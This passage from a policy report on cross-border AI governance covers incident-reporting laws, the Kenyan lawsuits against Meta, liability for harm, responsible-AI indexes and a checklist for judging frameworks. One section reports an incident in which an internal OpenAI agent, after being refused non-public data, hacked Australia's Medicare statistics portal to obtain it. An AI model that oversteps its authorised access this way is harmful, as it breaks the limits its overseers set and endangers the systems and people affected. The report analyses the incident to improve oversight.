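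None of the four requires anyone to notify a foreign country affected by an incident. The EU comes closest, since an American provider would have to tell the Spanish authorities about harm in Spain, but it would have no such duty towards Malawi. California's SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so Malawi would have to look for its case in an anonymised annual summary.

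The child's injury would probably not count in California, where a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's definition is much wider and could include welfare software that discriminates, but the postponement of the high-risk duties probably delays this reporting too.

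The deadlines are also hard to compare because they start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that took a month to make that determination could report later under New York's rule than under California's, despite New York's shorter deadline.

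### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, which was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

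| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

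More than half of the delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a reporting deadline alone would not have prevented that part of the delay, though a duty to check agents' logs every week might have. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard 26 days earlier, and even a 15-day deadline would have meant hearing two weeks earlier. But New York's law was not yet in force, the breach probably fell outside California's definition because nobody was hurt, and both laws require reports to go to American officials.

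Australia could at least make itself heard after the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a UN speech and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

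A less influential country might have no inbox for security tip-offs and no specialists to confirm the fault, and Altman might not take its president's call. It would also have more trouble getting the evidence. Under an agreement with the United States, Australian investigators can order data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases. By the end of 2025, no African or Latin American country had such an agreement, so their investigators usually had to send requests through the US Justice Department, which can take many months.

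US federal law offers another route by letting foreign litigants ask American courts to order the disclosure of evidence. The Gambia tried this in 2020 to get Facebook's records for its genocide case against Myanmar. One judge ordered Facebook to hand over a large amount of material, and another later cut the order back. Small countries can therefore get some records this way if they can pay American lawyers and wait for the courts to decide.

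A country can also require notification in its own law. Kenya's data protection law covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, and gives them 72 hours to report a breach that puts those people at risk. However, a law limited to personal data wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach if OpenAI's account is right.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Since 2022 Kenyan courts have been deciding whether they can hear claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The main cases are about social media, but an AI developer could raise the same defence, that it has no registered office in the country and employs nobody there. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, describes three lawsuits:

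- Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content for a contractor called Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, inadequate mental health support and union-busting.
- Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group sued in December 2022, alleging that Facebook amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after posts attacking him spread on Facebook.
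- More than 180 moderators sued in March 2023 over their dismissal. They allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

Meta argues that Kenyan courts have no authority over it and that it never employed the moderators, but the courts have repeatedly let the cases continue. In 2023 one labour court judge kept Meta in Motaung's case after hearing that it offers products and earns advertising revenue in Kenya. Another called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked with its software. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge in September 2024. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court in the Ethiopian case relied on the content review centre that operated in Nairobi when the claimants sued.

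Some of these grounds would not work against a developer in California that sells chatbot subscriptions online. The developer might have no review centre or contractor in Kenya, in which case a claimant would have to rely on its sales there.

The claimants have had much less success getting a remedy. In June 2023 the labour court ordered medical and psychological care for the moderators, but the Court of Appeal later set aside orders on their working conditions, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Mediation failed. Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, and the labour court refused to suspend the case in the meantime, as The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed* reports.

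In the latest significant step in the moderators' cases, on 22 April 2026, the labour court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama and the state's safety authorities to face cross-examination on their written statements. The court, which is now hearing Motaung's petition together with the other moderators', also refused to dismiss his amended petition. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a hearing date. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether to admit new evidence. More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether Meta owes anyone compensation.

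A newer case, reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026), is closer to AI development. In August 2026, 30 workers sued Meta and Sama over work that included labelling videos from Meta's smart glasses to train AI. They want the court to cancel non-disclosure agreements that they claim silenced them even after they left. If such agreements also stop workers from talking to regulators, a reporting system loses some of its best witnesses.

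If Meta lost in Nairobi but had too few assets in Kenya to pay, the claimants might have to argue about jurisdiction again in California. Californian courts generally enforce foreign judgments for money, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant.

### Who should pay

Kenya's parliament is considering a bill that would stop outsourced workers from suing the client company, as the moderators sued Meta. The Senate's majority leader proposed the bill two months after Meta lost its appeal, and it would make outsourcing firms liable for workers' claims instead, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that in July 2026 the bill was before the National Assembly and unions were asking for changes to three clauses.

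The bill would make clear whom to sue, but the contractor may have little money and little control over the work. Suppose a court awards injured workers $2 million and the contractor has $200,000. If only the contractor is liable, the workers get a tenth of the award. If the client is jointly liable, they can collect the full amount from the client, and the two companies can argue afterwards about who pays. Joint liability also gives the client a reason to choose a contractor that provides proper counselling.

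For the chatbot in Malawi, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the error. The developer could have tested medical answers in Chichewa or warned against relying on them, the South African company could have restricted the chatbot to approved advice, and the clinic could have had a nurse check doses. The mother can't know which of them failed, because she can't see the logs. A court could let her sue all three and order them to disclose their records.

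The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and use some of these ideas. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. But the rules mainly cover death, injury and damage to property or data, so someone denied a loan because of biased software would need to claim under another law.

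### Would strict duties keep suppliers away?

Kenyan politicians have reason to worry about investors. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, tech workers who oppose the bill say in a petition that the majority leader confirmed companies had threatened to leave Kenya. Companies can benefit from such threats even if they don't mean them, but outsourced work can move quickly. Sama closed its moderation centre within a year of Motaung's lawsuit, eliminating more than 200 jobs. However, Meta's next contractor was also in Nairobi, and journalists reported in 2025 that moderators in Ghana were preparing their own lawsuits.

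A company that withdraws a product loses customers, and companies have reacted to strict rules in different ways. Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy the same year after an order from the privacy regulator, but brought it back within about a month with new privacy information and age checks. Small developers may be more likely to leave. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear.

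These examples come from rich markets, and a company would lose less by leaving Malawi. A small country would be wise, then, to avoid paperwork that no other country requires. It could adopt its neighbours' reporting form, accept one legal representative for the whole region, and give small developers simpler reporting duties. Liability for harm costs a careful supplier little until something goes wrong, so it probably deters fewer companies from operating there than a separate licence or audit would.

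### A shared system

The Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and within five months governments adopted a treaty requiring prompt notice to countries that a nuclear accident might affect. A group of countries could start a similar system for AI by putting the same duty to warn each other into their laws and contracts.

| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Common form | The OECD's form, always including the countries, languages and groups of people affected |
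| Deadline | A short notice within 72 hours of the first credible sign of harm, and a full report within 15 days |
| Contact points | A regional office staffed day and night, with a named official in each country |
| Confidentiality | Technical details only for those who must fix the fault, and a public summary within 90 days |
| Civil society | Anyone can submit a report in their own language and get a reply |
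| Legal aid | A regional fund for claimants, paid for by large developers |
| Help between regulators | Each regulator collects records for the others on request |

Counting the deadline from the first credible sign of an incident would produce some false alarms, so the first notice should be short. Staffing the contact point matters as much as the deadline, since OpenAI's email about Medicare went unread for almost 36 hours. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention already requires its members to have a contact point available at all hours, and some members could use theirs to receive these notices too.

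Confidentiality is harder to settle because the affected government may itself endanger the people involved. If a chatbot leaked the messages of gay users in Uganda, where homosexual acts are a crime, a report naming them could lead to arrests. The developer should warn those users directly and send the authorities only what they need to fix the fault. Civil society groups could use the public summaries to challenge a government that hid an incident. In California, members of the public can report incidents too, but officials have no duty to review their reports.

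Foxglove, a British nonprofit, helped the Kenyan claimants, but other claimants can't count on finding a charity. New York will charge large developers for the cost of oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A regional group could use a similar levy to fund legal aid. The aid should include the right to stay in the country or testify by video, because many of the Nairobi moderators were migrants who lost their work permits along with their jobs.

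Regulators can also share investigations. Britain and Australia jointly investigated Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of face images from the internet, and each then made its own decision. Clearview spent years contesting Britain's jurisdiction. Malawi's regulator would face the same problem with less money, so it would benefit most from an agreement with the regulator where the developer has its offices. For example, Malawi could agree to accept American test results and, in return, ask California to send it any incident report that concerns people in Malawi and to help it obtain the developer's logs.

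## Judging whether a framework meets the aim

A government that accepts foreign test certificates or signs an agreement on incident reports will want to know, a few years later, whether its people are better protected. Published indexes help with part of this by comparing what countries have done, but they don't assess a cross-border framework as a whole. A delegation therefore also needs its own questions.

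### The Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 135 countries and territories govern AI from a human rights perspective. The Global Center on AI Governance released this second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. Most of its funding was public money from Canada and Britain.

#### How researchers collected and scored the evidence

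Researchers with local knowledge looked for public evidence dated between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. A coordinator or regional supervisor checked each submission, then a second reviewer did, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries. They assessed 376 frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives. Governments had no say in whether the index covered them. The centre chose countries where it could find suitable researchers and partners, which left out Russia, Iran and Türkiye.

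Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, a separate methodology paper with the same main title, explain how the evidence becomes a score:

1. A country can earn up to 22 points on each of 17 policy subjects, such as redress, labour protection and linguistic diversity. Sixteen are for its laws and policies, and six are for government initiatives.
2. Researchers rate what civil society groups do and whether the government gives them a role in AI policy.
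3. The team adds 15 measures from other organisations, such as the rule of law and the affordability of phones.
4. It converts everything to a scale of 0 to 100 and combines the results, with policy counting for 60%, civil society for 10% and the wider conditions for 30%.
5. It cuts the total if the government has used AI in unacceptable ways. The cut is 4% for one type of misuse, 7% for two, 9% for three and 10% for four or more.

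The seven types of misuse are biometric surveillance, abusive policing, social scoring, cyberattacks, disinformation, AI in weapons or armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. Researchers found credible evidence of at least one type in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

#### What they found

In the table, a "case" is one country's framework on one subject, such as Kenya's rules on children's rights.

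| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Subjects covered per country, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Subjects covered per country, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Cases with a binding framework | 58% | 22% |
| Cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |

Global South countries are therefore adopting frameworks quickly, but people can seldom enforce them. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes weak implementation to a lack of money, infrastructure and expertise. In another, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, thinks frameworks stay non-binding because governments have little bargaining power over technology they depend on. We can't tell from the scores which explanation matters more. A third explanation is that many of the frameworks are new. Peru, for example, published a binding decree covering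 13 of the 17 subjects on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Since the first edition, researchers have recorded 76 cases in which protection became enforceable, 67 of them in the Global North. The EU AI Act accounts for 51, because it counts separately for each of the 21 EU countries in the index. Without those, 16 new cases remain in the Global North and nine in the Global South, so very few governments elsewhere passed binding rules. The researchers also finished before the EU postponed its high-risk duties, so some protections they counted as binding don't yet apply.

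Implementation often means teaching people about AI. Adams and colleagues found training courses and workshops in 70 countries but independent oversight bodies in only 28. Fifty-eight countries have a framework on redress, and 33 have a government initiative on it.

Civil society has a small part in national AI policies. Of the 135 countries, 73 have such a policy or an equivalent. Civil society groups were consulted on 37 of these policies, and only 25 give them a continuing role in participation or oversight.

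#### Interoperability before protection

Adams and colleagues warn that "systems may become interoperable before protections do". They find that regions agree mostly on technical safety and transparency, and much less on labour, the environment or other questions about whom the rules should protect. If governments connect their frameworks now, they will probably start with what they already agree on, such as test methods and documentation. Companies could then find it easier to sell a product in another country than people there would find it to exercise a right to complain about it. Countries that had little part in writing the rules would also have the least power to add the missing protections later.

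The scores support the first part of this argument, that protection is uneven. The rest is a prediction, since the index doesn't measure recognition agreements or track products across borders. Faveri and colleagues found no mutual recognition agreements between AI frameworks in 2025, so most of the feared connections don't exist yet. But existing crosswalks give some reason for concern, since the Singapore–United States crosswalk for generative AI barely covers Singapore's principle on human oversight.

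Adams and colleagues want a shared baseline that includes redress, non-discrimination, labour protection and public participation, which is close to a human rights minimum. They would let regions add their own priorities, and they urge Global South countries to negotiate the terms of interoperability together instead of adopting terms set elsewhere.

#### What the scores leave out

The index covers governments, and its penalty counts only their actions, not those of companies. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would therefore not have lowered the American score, even if it had happened in time for the index.

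The penalty is also small. The published scores reveal how much it cost particular countries.

| Country | Types of misuse | Score before penalty | Final score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 7.7 |
| China | 4 | 48.4 | 43.6 | 4.8 |
| United States | 2 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 4.0 |
| Myanmar | 1 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 0.5 |

The Netherlands came fifth but would have ranked first without the penalty. It lost more points than China for the same number of types of misuse because the penalty is a percentage of the score. Researchers also record no more than one case of each type, so a trial of face recognition at one station could count as much as a national surveillance network. The comparison is even less reliable because Dutch journalists and courts can expose misuse far more easily than Chinese ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect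 the scale or severity of abuse. It would be safer to read the record of misuse separately from the score.

The policy scores reward quantity as well as quality. Each government initiative earns two points, up to six, so three workshops on redress would earn more than one independent complaints body. For some types of document, a binding text earns only one point more than a non-binding one. Because civil society counts for 10% of the score, a government that excluded it could in theory still score 90.

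A low total may also have little to do with AI policy. Nigeria scores 51 for policy and Canada 46, but Canada ranks 25th overall and Nigeria 38th, mainly because Canada does much better on the wider conditions. Those conditions affect whether people can use their rights, but a health ministry deciding whether to copy a law should look at the policy score and then read the law.

Small differences in rank mean little. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the index with other reasonable methods and found that South Africa, ranked 77th, could have placed anywhere from 48th to 79th. China's range was 40th to 72nd.

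Some counts differ between the report's summary and its main text. The summary gives 164 of 215 recent frameworks as non-binding, while the main text gives 150 of 197, but both come to 76%. The number of countries where civil society has a working channel into AI governance is 36 (27%) in the summary and 40 (30%) in the main text. These differences don't affect the argument, but a delegation quoting a count should check it against the index's free data.

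### UNESCO's readiness assessments and the CAIDP index

Under UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, UNESCO and the country under study jointly examine whether the country's laws and institutions can cope with AI, and whether AI systems there fit UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. They produce a report with recommendations for that country rather than a rank. Officials may be more willing to act on findings they helped to produce, and they can supply documents that outsiders would not otherwise see. But they are unlikely to volunteer evidence of their own abuses. A readiness assessment is therefore most useful for planning reforms, and is a poor way to detect abuses such as secret facial recognition by the police.

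The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, publishes a yearly index that places countries in five tiers. Rotenberg, who founded CAIDP, reports in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026) that the 2026 edition covers 90 countries, up from 30 in 2021, and uses 12 measures. Rotenberg also states that a country that excludes civil society can't reach the top tier. This rule is better than giving participation a 10% weight, because a government can't make up for excluding people by publishing more strategies.

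However, four of CAIDP's 12 measures depend on whether a government has endorsed something, which takes little effort. One of the four is whether it has endorsed the Council of Europe convention. CAIDP campaigned for that treaty, and most Global South countries can't join it yet, so the measure penalises them for a decision that isn't theirs. Rotenberg says 45 countries have signed or ratified the convention, but the Council of Europe counts 21 signatories. The higher figure may include every EU member because the EU signed.

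The two indexes agree only roughly. Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are in CAIDP's top tier and in the top ten of the Global Index. Switzerland, Japan and Canada are also in CAIDP's top tier but rank 19th, 24th and 25th in the Global Index. CAIDP puts China and India in its fourth tier, while the Global Index ranks both in the top 50. A government could cite whichever result makes it look better, so a negotiator should ask which measures produced it.

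### A checklist for frameworks

The eight questions below apply to a treaty, a standard, a recognition agreement or a forum. The last column lists signs that people or countries took part in name only.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Signs of participation in name only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it give people definite rights? | Clauses that oblige members to prevent discrimination, tell people about AI decisions and provide human review | Affected groups appear in the preamble but in none of the duties |
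| 2. Does it cover companies and the state's own systems? | The clauses on scope and exemptions; public registers of government AI | Outsiders could comment on everything except the exemptions |
| 3. Who could write and block the text? | Names and countries of drafters, editors and voters from the first outline onwards | Global South speakers on the opening panel but not in the drafting group |
| 4. Did taking part change the result? | Successive drafts, set beside written proposals and the reasons for rejecting them | Organisers publish attendance figures but not what happened to proposals |
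| 5. Who pays for poorer members to take part? | A budget for several years that covers staff and research as well as travel | A donor pays for one trip and chooses the traveller |
| 6. Has anyone tested systems where people use them? | Results by language and group, with sample sizes and local graders | Local experts translate foreign prompts but have no say in the pass mark |
| 7. Can someone who is harmed get a remedy? | Numbers of complaints, decisions, corrections and payments, and how long they took | People can send in complaints, but nobody has the power to act on them |
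| 8. Can a country refuse? | A right to keep stricter rules, suspend recognition and leave; cases in which a member did so | Members always agree with the country that provides their funding or computing power |

Averaging the answers would repeat a weakness of the indexes. If each question were worth five points, a framework with full marks on seven questions and none on remedy would average 4.4, although people harmed under it would have no means of redress. Questions 1 and 7 are better treated as conditions that every framework must meet, and the others as a way to decide what to renegotiate. A framework that fails question 3 also needs a new drafting process, however good its text is.

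Whoever fills in the checklist should record "unknown" separately from "no". If a standards committee doesn't publish how it handled comments, outsiders can't tell whether participation changed anything, and they should first request the records. A ministry and a civil society group could also answer separately and compare their evidence, since the ministry may count a meeting as a consultation when the group remembers it as a briefing.

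Complaint figures are especially easy to misread. If one country receives 400 complaints about welfare software in a year and its neighbour receives six, the neighbour's software may be better, or its claimants may not know they can complain. The neighbour could find out by asking 100 people whose claims it refused whether they knew about the complaints office. If only ten did, the low figure would be weak evidence that the software was better.

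Before a country accepts another country's certificates, it can use the Global Index to check whether that country has binding rules on redress and impact assessment, and whether those rules provide for monitoring and a body to carry them out. It should then ask that country for results, because the Index does not measure whether the rules work.

### Applying the checklist

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention and the UN's Global Dialogue have nearly opposite strengths. These answers describe them as of early December 2026.

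| Question | Framework Convention | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definite rights | Mostly, once in force, though states choose many of the measures | No; its summary creates no duties |
| 2. Companies and state systems | Partly; states choose how to cover companies, and security is exempt | Open to discussion, except for military AI |
| 3. Drafting power | Narrow; no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia negotiated | Every UN member can speak, but two co-chairs write the summary |
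| 4. Effect of taking part | Partly; observers could comment but missed the final compromises | Unclear; nobody has to explain what happened to a proposal |
| 5. Funding | Little help for poorer countries, and new parties must contribute to costs | Voluntary donations for travel |
| 6. Local testing | Members must assess risks, but not in every language people use | None required |
| 7. Remedy | Yes on paper, through a complaint to an authority | No |
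| 8. Freedom to refuse | Yes; members can protect people more strictly or leave | Yes, but there is nothing binding to refuse |

The convention comes much closer to meeting the two conditions, but it isn't in force and would protect few people in the Global South. On question 4, Rotenberg credits civil society groups with keeping private companies within the convention's scope, which was a partial gain.

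The Dialogue fails both conditions, but it was never meant to create duties. The failure is a reason not to count a seat there as protection, but it isn't a reason to stay away. The Dialogue's strength is that governments excluded from the convention can propose wording that others may later turn into law. Even there, being allowed to speak gives a government less influence than being allowed to draft.

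Both sets of answers could change in 2027. A few more ratifications would bring the convention into force, and an invitation to an African or Asian state would begin to widen its membership. The Dialogue can be judged by the "common understandings" that governments are due to discuss in New York in May. If that text links the acceptance of foreign tests to protection from discrimination and a way to complain, the Dialogue will have helped set a minimum that negotiators can cite elsewhere. If the text only encourages interoperability, a delegation could reasonably put more of its effort into procurement clauses and regional agreements, where it can write the conditions itself.
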